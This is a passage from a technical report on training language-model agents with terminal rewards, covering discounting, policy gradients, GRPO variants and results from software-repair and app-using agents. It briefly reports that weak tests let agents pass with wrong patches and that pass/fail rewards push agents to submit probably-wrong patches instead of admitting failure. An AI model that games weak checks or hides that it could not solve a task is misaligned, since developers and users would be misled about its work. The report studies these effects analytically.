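*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) numbers the actions from 0 to T, so an episode has T+1 actions. *PGPO* (2026), another training method for agents, writes the discount factor as η. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) calls the return-to-go the "reward-to-go".

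### Return-to-go as an input

The term "return-to-go" is also well known from the Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that learns from recorded episodes. At each step, the model receives a return-to-go as part of its input and learns to predict the recorded action. During training, the return-to-go is the total reward the recorded agent collected from that step onward, usually undiscounted. When the model acts, the future reward is unknown, so the user supplies a target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. With a sparse terminal reward, a target of 1 would stay at 1 until the end of the episode.

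In the rest of this report, the return-to-go is a label computed after the episode. It affects how training changes the agent, but the agent never receives it as an input.

Asking a model for a return of 1 is also different from maximizing the expected return. Suppose that, for the bug with two possible causes, the recorded agent never inspected and chose *patch A* and *patch B* equally often. *Patch A* succeeded in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all runs and *patch B* in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so 60% of the successful runs contain *patch A*. A model that learned these frequencies exactly and received a target of 1 would choose *patch A* 60% of the time and succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. An agent that maximized its expected return without inspecting would always choose *patch A* and succeed 60% of the time.

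### When discounting changes the best policy

If every episode has the same length T, discounting cannot change which policy is best. The expected return from the start is

E[R_0] = γ^(T−1) · P(success)

The factor γ^(T−1) is positive and the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest success rate also has the highest discounted return. Adalat and colleagues prove this for games between several learning agents, where discounting also leaves the equilibria unchanged.

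Most language-model agents, however, choose when to submit, so T varies from run to run. The expected return is then E[γ^(T−1) r_{T-1}], and γ^(T−1) stays inside the average. If two policies are equally likely to succeed and one always finishes sooner, discounting favors the faster one. It can also favor a faster policy that succeeds less often. Suppose that policy 1 takes T₁ turns and succeeds with probability p₁, while policy 2 takes T₂ turns, which is more, and succeeds with probability p₂. Policy 1 has the higher return if

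p₁ / p₂ > γ^(T₂ − T₁)

For example, one policy might have a 50% chance of success in 10 turns and another an 80% chance in 20. The faster policy has the higher expected discounted return if the ratio of the probabilities, 0.625, is greater than γ¹⁰. This is true at γ = 0.95, where γ¹⁰ is 0.599, but not at γ = 0.99, where it is 0.904.

With discounting, the agent gets a higher return by succeeding sooner, but it has no reason to abandon a hopeless task, because a failed run has a return of zero however long it lasts.

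Adalat and colleagues also bound the distortion. If no episode exceeds H steps, the discount factor multiplies each success by at least γ^H and at most 1, so

γ^H · P(success) ≤ expected discounted return ≤ P(success)

The gap between the success rate and the discounted return is therefore at most 1 − γ^H. To keep it below a chosen tolerance ξ for every policy, it is enough that

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

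Under the same condition, an agent that maximizes discounted return instead of success rate loses at most ξ in success rate. The policy with the highest discounted return has a success rate at least as high as that return. Its return is at least as high as the most reliable policy's return, which is within ξ of the best possible success rate.

For long tasks, γ must be very close to 1 to meet the condition. With a tolerance of 0.05, γ must be at least 0.9974 for a limit of 20 turns, 0.9990 for 50 turns and 0.9997 for 150 turns. With γ = 0.95 and a limit of 50 turns, the guaranteed tolerance is 0.92, which is almost no guarantee. This is a worst case, and the actual loss depends on how much the extra turns would improve the chance of success.

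### How long an investigation is worth

In the bug example, suppose that finding the cause takes k turns instead of one. An agent that investigates, patches and submits takes k + 2 actions and always succeeds, so its return from the start is γ^(k+1). An agent that applies *patch A* at once and submits has an expected return of 0.6γ. Investigating is better if

γ^k > 0.6

At γ = 0.95, an agent with a good estimate of these returns would investigate for up to 9 turns to raise its success rate from 60% to 100%, since 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.630 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. The maximum is 4 turns at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, any investigation that fits within the turn limit is worthwhile.

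When a guess is less likely to succeed, a longer investigation can be worthwhile despite discounting. In general, k extra turns that raise the success rate from p to q increase the expected discounted return if γ^k > p/q. If a guess succeeds 5% of the time and an investigation raises this to 50%, the investigation can take up to 44 turns at γ = 0.95.

Discounting discourages a final check even more strongly. An extra turn is worthwhile only if it multiplies the probability of success by more than 1/γ, or about 1.053 at γ = 0.95. An agent that is already 96% sure of its patch therefore does better by submitting immediately, even if one more turn were certain to remove any remaining mistake. At γ = 0.99, it should take that turn.

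### Three experiments

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the agent learns whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. When the researchers trained with lower values of the discount factor γ, the agent took fewer turns, and the average approached the optimum, which they put at log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6. They report that the agent learned binary search only with γ below 1.

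The training method gave each turn its own return, then subtracted the average over all turns in the batch and divided by the standard deviation. GRPO would have worked differently, because it treats the whole interaction as one action with one reward, which fixes γ at 1. Liu and colleagues list the game among the environments that offer rewards at every turn, so it is also not a pure case of a terminal reward.

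Zainullina and colleagues varied γ without retraining the software-repair agent. They trained critics, each with a different γ, to predict the return-to-go R_t of recorded repair runs. At each turn, the agent proposed four actions and took the one for which the critic predicted the highest return. As γ approached 1, the agent solved more problems and its runs became longer. When the researchers read the runs, they found that a higher γ kept the agent from skipping important steps, such as reproducing the bug or testing the repair.

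This pattern follows from the formula for R_t. At any point, the critic's target for `submit` is the undiscounted chance that the current patch is correct, while its target for running the tests is the chance of eventual success multiplied by at least one factor of γ. A low γ therefore raises the value of `submit` relative to every action that delays it.

**Using apps.** Ma and colleagues trained agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which a task might be to move one alarm and disable the others. They used Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, 90 training tasks and three training runs per setting. Their method, ProCredit, adds a reward for each turn that makes more of the task's checks pass. It compares whole runs by their undiscounted scores and individual turns by their returns, so γ affects only the comparison of turns. They also varied γ in GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns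 taken from the same state. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9B | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35B | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Removing the discount raised ProCredit's score by about 3 points for the 4B model and by about 10 and 13.5 points for the two larger models. The gain for the 4B model is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 points at γ = 0.95. The gains for the larger models are clearer. With discounting, ProCredit scored below ordinary GRPO on both larger models, where GRPO reached 72.8% and 75.0%.

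Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. Adding a turn that changes nothing in the environment delays all later rewards by one step, so their contribution to the return of every earlier turn shrinks by a fraction 1 − γ, or 5% at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the added turn reads necessary information or is pointless.

Discounting's penalty on longer runs is easiest to see when all of an agent's attempts at a task succeed. At γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest average credit per turn in more than 90% of such groups. When the researchers recomputed the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%, so discounting was training the agent to favor shorter runs even when every run had succeeded.

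The trained agents became briefer, as the next table shows. Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks by how often agents trained with GRPO had solved them.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
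| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The 4B agent used about three fewer turns on easy tasks, with almost no drop in its success rate. The 9B agent's success rate fell by nearly seven points on easy tasks, by 14 points on medium tasks and by half on hard tasks.

### Why the results are compatible

The experiments differ in what the extra turns achieve. In the guessing game, a careless agent can still find the number if it has enough turns, because each answer narrows the range. Extra guesses add little to its success rate, so p₁/p₂ is close to 1 and any γ below 1 favors the shorter strategy. With γ = 1 and a reward only for finding the number, binary search would have the same return as a slow search that always finishes in time, whereas discounting gives binary search a higher return.

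In software repair and AppWorld, by contrast, many of the extra turns are part of solving the task. An agent that skips a test or fails to read a list finishes sooner but succeeds less often, so rewarding speed through discounting lowers the success rate.

That trade does not fully explain the AppWorld losses. On hard tasks, discounting shortened the 9B agent's runs by about seven turns and lowered its success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. The ratio of the success rates is 0.51, which is below 0.95^7.1 (about 0.69), so by the inequality above, the longer and more reliable behavior had the higher return even after discounting. This estimate is rough because the average lengths include failed runs, but it suggests that training shortened the runs more than the discounted return justified.

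One possible reason is that the agent learned to be brief on tasks it could already solve and then did the same on harder ones. This explanation fits a further test by Ma and colleagues, who applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded. The 9B agent's average number of turns on hard tasks still fell from 31.2 to 28.1, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. The 4B agent hardly changed. Discounting the other groups did further damage, since removing the discount from them raised the overall score at all three model sizes.

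The length of the task matters too. Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with the help of code, using at most three turns. The average scores on two benchmarks were 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. They conclude that 0.9 is best, but its lead over no discounting is only 0.7 points. Without the partial rewards that their method gives to failed attempts, discounting lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. With at most two turns of delay, γ = 0.9 reduces the final reward by at most 19%, so a small effect is unsurprising.

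An experiment outside language models supports matching γ to the time scale of the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent collected 40 rewards scattered around two points. The best discount factor was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when the rewards lay close together and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when they were more spread out. An agent that collects rewards throughout an episode can do well with a horizon shorter than the episode, but if the only reward comes at the end, the horizon has to cover the steps from the first decision that matters to that reward.

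### Turn limits and length penalties

Developers who want agents that finish quickly can keep γ at 1 and change the reward or the environment. The simplest method is to give a reward of 0 to runs that exceed a turn limit, but this gives the agent no incentive to use fewer turns than the limit allows. Yang and colleagues describe several variants for single answers. One tightens the limit in rounds as the model learns to shorten its reasoning, another states a length budget in the prompt, and a third increases the penalty while answers are too long and relaxes it afterwards.

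Golubev and colleagues added a penalty for long runs to the test result:

R_final = R + R_length

where R is the verifier's grade and, for a run of T turns,

- R_length = 0 if T < L
- R_length = (L − T) / (T_max − L) if T ≥ L

Here L is the number of turns at which the penalty starts, and T_max is the maximum number of turns. The penalty term decreases linearly from 0 at L to −1 at T_max. It was adapted from a penalty on tokens, since turns are a better measure of the length of an agent's task.

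The table compares the methods using illustrative values of L = 40 and T_max = 80. It shows the return at the first action for γ = 0.99.

| Run | γ = 1, no adjustment | γ = 0.99 | Limit of 50 turns | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 20 turns | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Success in 60 turns | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success in 80 turns | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure in 20 turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
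| Failure in 60 turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Failure in 80 turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Unlike discounting, the length penalty does not affect runs shorter than L, so an agent can take time to reproduce a bug or run a test without losing reward. It also distinguishes long failures from short ones, which was useful to Golubev and colleagues because their longest runs often came from an agent stuck in a repetitive loop. They warn that removing such runs from the training data also removes the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping.

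With the values in the table, the penalty subtracts 0.025 from the return for each turn past the 40th, so an extra turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the expected return by 1% per turn, which is only 0.002 when the chance of success is 20%. On difficult tasks, the penalty therefore reduces the return much more than discounting does once a run has passed the threshold. If all the attempts in a GRPO group fail, a penalty on the longer ones also gives the shortest failure the highest return, and training then encourages the agent to fail quickly.

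A length penalty does not always make an agent's runs shorter. Golubev and colleagues trained in two stages and doubled the maximum number of turns for the second. The average run became much longer, more runs ended in a submission, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. Several other settings, including context length and task difficulty, changed at the same time, so the gain is not evidence that the penalty helped.

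### Current practice

Yang and colleagues found in June 2026 that nearly all language-model training frameworks used γ = 1 and that researchers rarely tried other values. They suggested a γ below 1 as a simple way to control length, but the AppWorld results are a reason to check the success rate when using it on long tasks.

A few methods for agents keep a discount. GiGPO's default discount factor is 0.95, which its developers adopted without testing alternatives, according to Ma and colleagues. *PGPO* allows any discount factor above 0 and up to 1.

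Many other areas of reinforcement learning need a discount because the task never ends and the undiscounted rewards could sum to infinity. An episode with a turn limit and one final reward has a finite return without a discount. With γ = 1, the expected return from the start equals the success rate.

Setting γ = 1 makes one theoretical guarantee unusable. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, guarantees that each update improves the policy if the new policy stays within a certain distance of the old one. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) gives that distance as (1 − γ)/(8γ). It is about 0.0066 at γ = 0.95, 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, where the guarantee permits no change to the policy. Li, Tsu and colleagues argue that language models need γ = 1 anyway, because the correctness of a response often becomes clear only at its end.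 They still limit the size of each update, but they choose the limit by experiment and give up the original guarantee.

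## Training a policy on terminal rewards

After a run ends, the training program has the run's history and a single grade. Policy-gradient methods use these to adjust the probability of every action the model took. They require no knowledge of how the environment works, but they depend on comparing successful runs with failed ones, and on hard tasks there may be no successful runs.

### The policy gradient

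Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the language model and π_θ for the resulting policy. With γ = 1, the goal of training is to raise the success rate

J(θ) = E[r_{T-1}]

The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J changes with each of these numbers. The training program can't calculate it by differentiating the verifier or the agent's computer, since neither is a known formula. Instead, the derivation starts from the probability of a complete run. Let ω be the full record of a run, including the hidden states:

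P_θ(ω) = P(z_0) · O(o_0 | z_0) · ∏_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) · W(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) · O(o_{t+1} | z_{t+1})

where t runs from 0 to T−1. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. P(z_0), W and O do not depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero and the unknown terms drop out:

∇ log P_θ(ω) = Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

J is the sum of P_θ(ω) times the grade over all possible runs. Since ∇P = P · ∇ log P, it follows that

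∇J = E[ r_{T-1} · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The program can estimate this average by sampling runs. The grade may depend on hidden states, but the estimate doesn't require them, because the formula contains only the grade, histories and actions.

We can check the formula on the bug with two possible causes. Suppose the agent inspects with probability q, otherwise applies *patch A* blindly, and does everything else correctly. Its success rate is q + 0.6(1 − q), whose derivative with respect to q is 0.4. In the formula, ∇ log π is 1/q for a run with an inspection and −1/(1 − q) for a run without one. The average of reward times ∇ log π is q · 1 · (1/q) − (1 − q) · 0.6 · 1/(1 − q) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which matches the derivative.

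### The weight of each action

If an environment also pays rewards during the run, an action should not receive credit for rewards that came before it. These drop out on average because the probabilities of all actions at a history add up to 1:

Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) by anything already settled before the agent chose a_t therefore adds zero on average. Only the rewards from step t onward remain, and their discounted sum is the return-to-go R_t. The gradient of the expected discounted return is

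E[ Σ_t γ^t R_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Most practical algorithms leave out the factor γ^t and weight each action by R_t alone. Liu, Sims and colleagues do this in their version of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method.

With a single terminal reward, the exact weight γ^t R_t equals γ^(T−1) r_{T-1}, which is the same for every action in the run. Dropping the factor γ^t gives later actions more weight when γ < 1. At γ = 1 the two versions agree, and each action's weight is the terminal reward r_{T-1}.

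### Baselines

If the weight is the grade itself, successful runs raise the probability of every action the agent took, and failed runs have no effect. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline b from the return can reduce the noise. By the argument above, this leaves the estimate's average unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action being weighted.

Suppose the agent in the example inspects half the time, so its success rate is 0.8. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from a single run has a variance of 3.04. Subtracting a baseline of 0.8 from each grade reduces the variance to 0.48. The estimate averages 0.4 in both cases, but with the baseline the program needs only about a sixth as many runs for the same precision.

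Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from several runs at the same task. For G runs with grades r^(1) to r^(G), the advantage of run i is

A^(i) = (r^(i) − r̄) / (σ + δ)

where r̄ is the mean grade, σ is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token the model wrote in run i receives the weight A^(i).

A separate baseline for each history would be more precise, but the program would have to sample several continuations from every turn. Liu, Sims and colleagues point out that the cost of this grows exponentially. GRPO therefore compares runs only from the initial history, which they all share. (The alternative is to train a critic.)

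### Which tokens count

The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The history also contains tokens from the environment, such as error messages and file listings. These come from O, which does not appear in the gradient, so the program must exclude them from the sum, a step called masking. Without masking, an update after a successful run would also train the model to predict the error messages it had read. Song and colleagues mask environment output in both reinforcement learning and the supervised training before it.

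The remaining tokens must be exactly those the model sampled. Software that runs agents often converts the model's output to text and back at each turn, which can split the same text into different tokens. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent project that trained a command-line agent with 122 billion parameters, therefore keeps the original tokens from each turn.

GRPO also has to correct for changes in the policy, because it often makes several updates from one batch of runs. It multiplies the advantage of each token by the ratio

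ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that generated the run. The method removes the incentive to move ρ outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that the advantage favors. This step, called clipping, keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

### A group of ten runs

Suppose we run the bug task ten times, drawing the bug's cause independently each time. Five runs inspect first, and all succeed. The other five apply *patch A* without inspecting, and three succeed. The mean grade is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5 and each failure has −0.8/0.4 = −2.

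A blind patch that happens to work receives the same grade, +0.5, as a repair made after an inspection, so no single grade shows that inspecting helped. But blind patches average (3 × 0.5 − 2 × 2)/5 = −0.5, while runs with an inspection average +0.5. Training therefore shifts the agent toward inspecting.

These averages match the effect of the first action on the chance of success. That chance is 0.8 before the agent acts. Inspecting raises it by 0.2 to 1, and patching blindly lowers it by 0.2 to 0.6. Dividing these changes by the standard deviation gives +0.5 and −0.5. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) states more generally that, with a terminal reward, an action's true advantage is the change in the success probability, and that GRPO can recover this credit through group statistics.

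In a real repository, all ten runs work on the same bug. If the cause is A, all of them succeed and every advantage is 0. If it is B, the five inspecting runs succeed with an advantage of +1 and the five blind runs fail with an advantage of −1. Averaged over both causes, the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. The direction is the same as before, but all the learning comes from the 40% of bugs that *patch A* does not fix.

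### Variants of GRPO

Song and colleagues compare each run's reward with the mean reward of the other runs in its group. In the group above, this leave-one-out baseline gives a success 1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22 and a failure −8/9 ≈ −0.89. Both values are 10/9 times the difference between the run's reward and the mean of the whole group, so with groups of equal size the change affects only the size of the update.

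They also omit the division by the standard deviation. That division gives very easy and very hard tasks relatively more influence. If one of ten runs succeeds, the absolute differences from the mean add up to 1.8, compared with 5 if five succeed. After the division, the totals are 6 and 10.

The original GRPO divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a long failed run receives a smaller penalty than one in a short failed run. This favors short successful runs and long failed ones. Song and colleagues divide by a fixed constant instead, while DAPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, averages over all tokens in the batch.

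DAPO also raises the upper limit on the ratio. With a limit of 1.2, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each round, which helps the agent keep trying different approaches.

GRPO is less well suited to multi-turn tasks with rewards at every turn, because it applies one weight to the whole run and ignores when the rewards arrived. In tests by Liu, Sims and colleagues, GRPO did reasonably well on single-answer problems but fell behind on games with rewards at every turn. REINFORCE with returns normalized over the whole batch matched or beat GRPO in all eight environments.

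### Groups without a signal

If all the runs in a group receive the same grade, every advantage is zero. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this for a task with success rate p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a 5% success rate, a group of ten runs contains no success with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that all ten succeed is negligible. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 runs.

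A binary grade also carries little information. Its average information content is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 5% success rate it is 0.29 bits. A success there carries 4.3 bits, because it is surprising, but each of the far more common failures carries only 0.07.

| Success rate | Groups of ten without a signal | Information per grade |
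|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.08 bits |
| 5% | 60% | 0.29 bits |
| 20% | 11% | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 11% | 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 60% | 0.29 bits |

These figures are for tasks that all have the same success rate. But Song and colleagues found that most tasks in four datasets were either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. If a tenth of the tasks have a success rate of 50% and the rest are never solved, the average is still 5%, but 90% of groups have no signal. The 60% in the table is the lowest possible share of such groups for an average of 5%.

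Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, also argue for a target pass rate of 50%. A group with k successes out of N rollouts contains k(N − k) pairs of a success and a failure. In a group of ten, five successes give 25 pairs, while one success gives 9. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reaches the same target from an approximate analysis of the size of the GRPO gradient.

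Groups can have identical rewards for different reasons as training progresses. At the start of one sparse-reward experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups had no success, and this share fell as the policy improved. Groups in which every run succeeds become more common later in training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout the training of a phone-operating agent and tended to increase, because the agent became more consistent in both its successes and its failures.

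In the worst case, the policy never earns a reward to learn from. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering agent trained with groups of four and a reward for exactly matching the reference answer. The task reward stayed at zero throughout several hundred steps. Giving partial credit for overlapping words solved the problem.

### Warm-up on successful runs

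Researchers usually raise the success rate with supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting success rate matters by rewarding a model only when its output contained a particular line from a film. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to. The two models differ in other ways, but varying the starting probability of a single model had a similar effect. Models learned quickly after supervised training that included the line and did not learn at all after training that suppressed it.

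The successful runs for a warm-up can come from the model itself or from stronger models. Song and colleagues used two stronger models. The warm-up raised their 32-billion-parameter agent from below 10% on SWE-bench Verified to 57.8%, a much larger gain than the 3.6 points from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to 33.4%.

Training on a model's own successful runs raises the log-probability of every action in those runs and ignores the failures. The policy gradient without a baseline does the same when the grade is 0 or 1. However, the warm-up trains on a fixed set of runs, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones with the updated policy.

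### Filtering and resampling

Developers can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Song and colleagues ran each task several times and kept only those with both successes and failures. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the selection at every training step, keeping the tasks whose rewards varied most. Without this filter, an agent trained with PPO on the game Frozen Lake collapsed after about 100 steps. Keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse to about step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. In one run, the spread of rewards gave an early warning, dropping sharply at step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90. The models had half a billion parameters, and the filter helped GRPO less than PPO.

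DAPO discards groups with identical grades and samples other tasks until it has a full batch of useful comparisons. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the runs in discarded groups have already used compute, and proposes stopping such groups partway through. GRESO uses earlier results to predict which tasks will give no signal, and skips them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that shift effort between kinds of task or derive an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token.

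Zhu and colleagues instead change the starting point of the runs. If only one or two of eight runs succeed, their program replays the first part of a successful run and has the agent continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays part of a failed run. It adjusts the length of the replayed part to bring the success rate close to 50%, and masks the replayed actions so they receive no credit. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on software repair, this method raised the number of groups with mixed grades from about 26 to about 37 of the 64 in a batch. The model reached the ordinary method's best score on SWE-bench Verified, 27.4%, in half the time, and its own best was 29.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model roughly matched its best score from ordinary training 1.55 times as fast.

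### Training a 72-billion-parameter agent in 2025

Golubev and colleagues combined most of these steps in one of the first large experiments of this kind. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified and often wrote commands in the wrong format.

The 7,249 tasks were selected from the 21,336 in SWE-rebench, a collection of Python issues. The selection excludes tasks that required the agent to guess particular names, tasks whose fix changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines, tasks that a language model had rated poorly, and tasks whose test results varied across 50 runs.

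For the warm-up, the model attempted each task ten times, which gave 6,548 successful runs, about 9% of the total. It was then trained once on these runs, with turns that had caused a formatting error masked. Its score rose to 20.5%.

In the first stage of reinforcement learning, each iteration sampled 300 tasks and ran the agent ten times on each, with up to 40 turns and 65,000 tokens of context. The program added a length penalty to the test result, normalized the rewards within each group of ten, dropped runs with zero advantage and updated the model with DAPO. The score rose to 35.7% and then leveled off.

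In the second stage, the researchers doubled the context to 131,000 tokens and the turn limit to 80. They removed tasks that the agent had never solved and tasks it already solved about two thirds of the time, which left 2,028. Each iteration now used 100 tasks. The score reached 39.0%. The two stages together took more than 100 iterations on 128 H200 GPUs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, best of ten | New tasks, May 2025 | New tasks, June 2025 |
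|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After warm-up | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After stage 1 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After stage 2 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

In the "best of ten" column, a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. This score rose by 15 points during reinforcement learning, so training did more than make the agent consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

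The evidence for the second stage is weaker. On the new tasks, which were not in the training set, the changes from stage 1 are within the margin of error. The stage 1 model was tested with 65,000 tokens of context and the stage 2 model with 131,000, so some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from the larger context.

The method depends on correct probabilities. Midway through training, a software upgrade accidentally switched on settings that exclude unlikely tokens during sampling. Test scores improved at first, but performance declined after five to ten iterations. The updates were biased because the runs no longer came from π_old, which the ratio ρ requires. Performance recovered once the researchers restored ordinary sampling.

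Golubev and colleagues also point out that a reward of 0 or 1 encourages an agent to submit a patch even when the patch is probably wrong. A wrong patch and an honest refusal both receive 0, so the agent has no reason to admit it could not solve the task.

### Results in 2026

By late 2026, much smaller models had passed these scores. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. The training relied on test results at the end of each run. The starting models were much better than Qwen2.5-72B, so the improvement since 2025 reflects better base models as well as better training. The table adds the results of Yang, Shi and colleagues, whose terminal reward was the number of checks passed.

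| Model and training tasks | Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-SWE 4B, 3,606 unmodified tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 47.4% | 62.0% |
| Arctic-SWE 4B, 7,500 selected tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| Arctic-SWE 9B, 7,500 selected tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| Arctic-SWE 4B, 7,500 selected tasks | SWE-bench Pro, version 1 | 25.0% | 38.3% |
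| Arctic-SWE 9B, 7,500 selected tasks | SWE-bench Pro, version 1 | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| T1 122B, 15,000 command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 64.0% |

Larger models train on similar tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter coding model trained on large numbers of synthetic tasks with executable environments. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scores 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, which provides a point of comparison for the small models.

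Yang, Shi and colleagues first tried a pass-or-fail reward, but never got above the supervised model's score. They attribute their later success partly to a more detailed reward. But the first attempt also used different tasks and an untrained critic, so comparing the two attempts does not isolate the effect of the reward.

In *Arctic-SWE*, the agent had trouble retaining what it had learned. To test this, *Arctic-SWE* trained the 4B model repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already solve at least occasionally. Two public training programs reached a success rate of about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was that training gave every action equal weight. If the model wrote a malformed command, the agent software gave it a hint and let it continue, so a later success also reinforced the malformed command. The researchers ended such runs with a reward of 0 and checked the model's raw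 output for format errors. They also corrected numerical differences between the software that ran the model and the software that trained it. The success rate then reached 95.8% without a collapse.

The quality of the tests also mattered. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, 5,351 accepted a plausible but wrong patch. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained two models on 4,889 of these tasks, one with the original tests and the other with stricter ones. The model trained with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other scored at most 55.5% in 350. After 250 updates, the model trained with the original tests appeared to have mastered 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other, presumably because the original tests accepted some wrong patches. By contrast, Zhang found that weak tests made almost no difference on short programming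 tasks. Most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single training run per setting.

Filtering hurt the smaller model's performance. The program retired a task once all eight runs in a group had solved it. The 4B model solved about 95% of its retired tasks after 350 updates but about 85% after 500. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points in the 200 updates after its peak. The training reward hardly showed the decline because it counted every retired task as solved. The 9B model, trained on the same tasks with the same rule, solved about 97% of its retired tasks after 500 updates. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the 4B model lacks the capacity to retain old tasks while learning new ones.

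## Estimating success before the episode ends

The final grade applies to a whole run, but the chance of success changes during it. An estimate of that chance at each turn would indicate which actions helped. An agent could also use it to choose its next action or to abandon a failing run. Unless someone runs the verifier partway through, the estimate has to come from how similar runs ended.

### Value, action-value and advantage

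The value of a history s is the expected return-to-go if the agent continues from there with its policy π:

V(s) = E_π[R_t | s_t = s]

The action-value also fixes the next action:

Q(s, a) = E_π[R_t | s_t = s, a_t = a]

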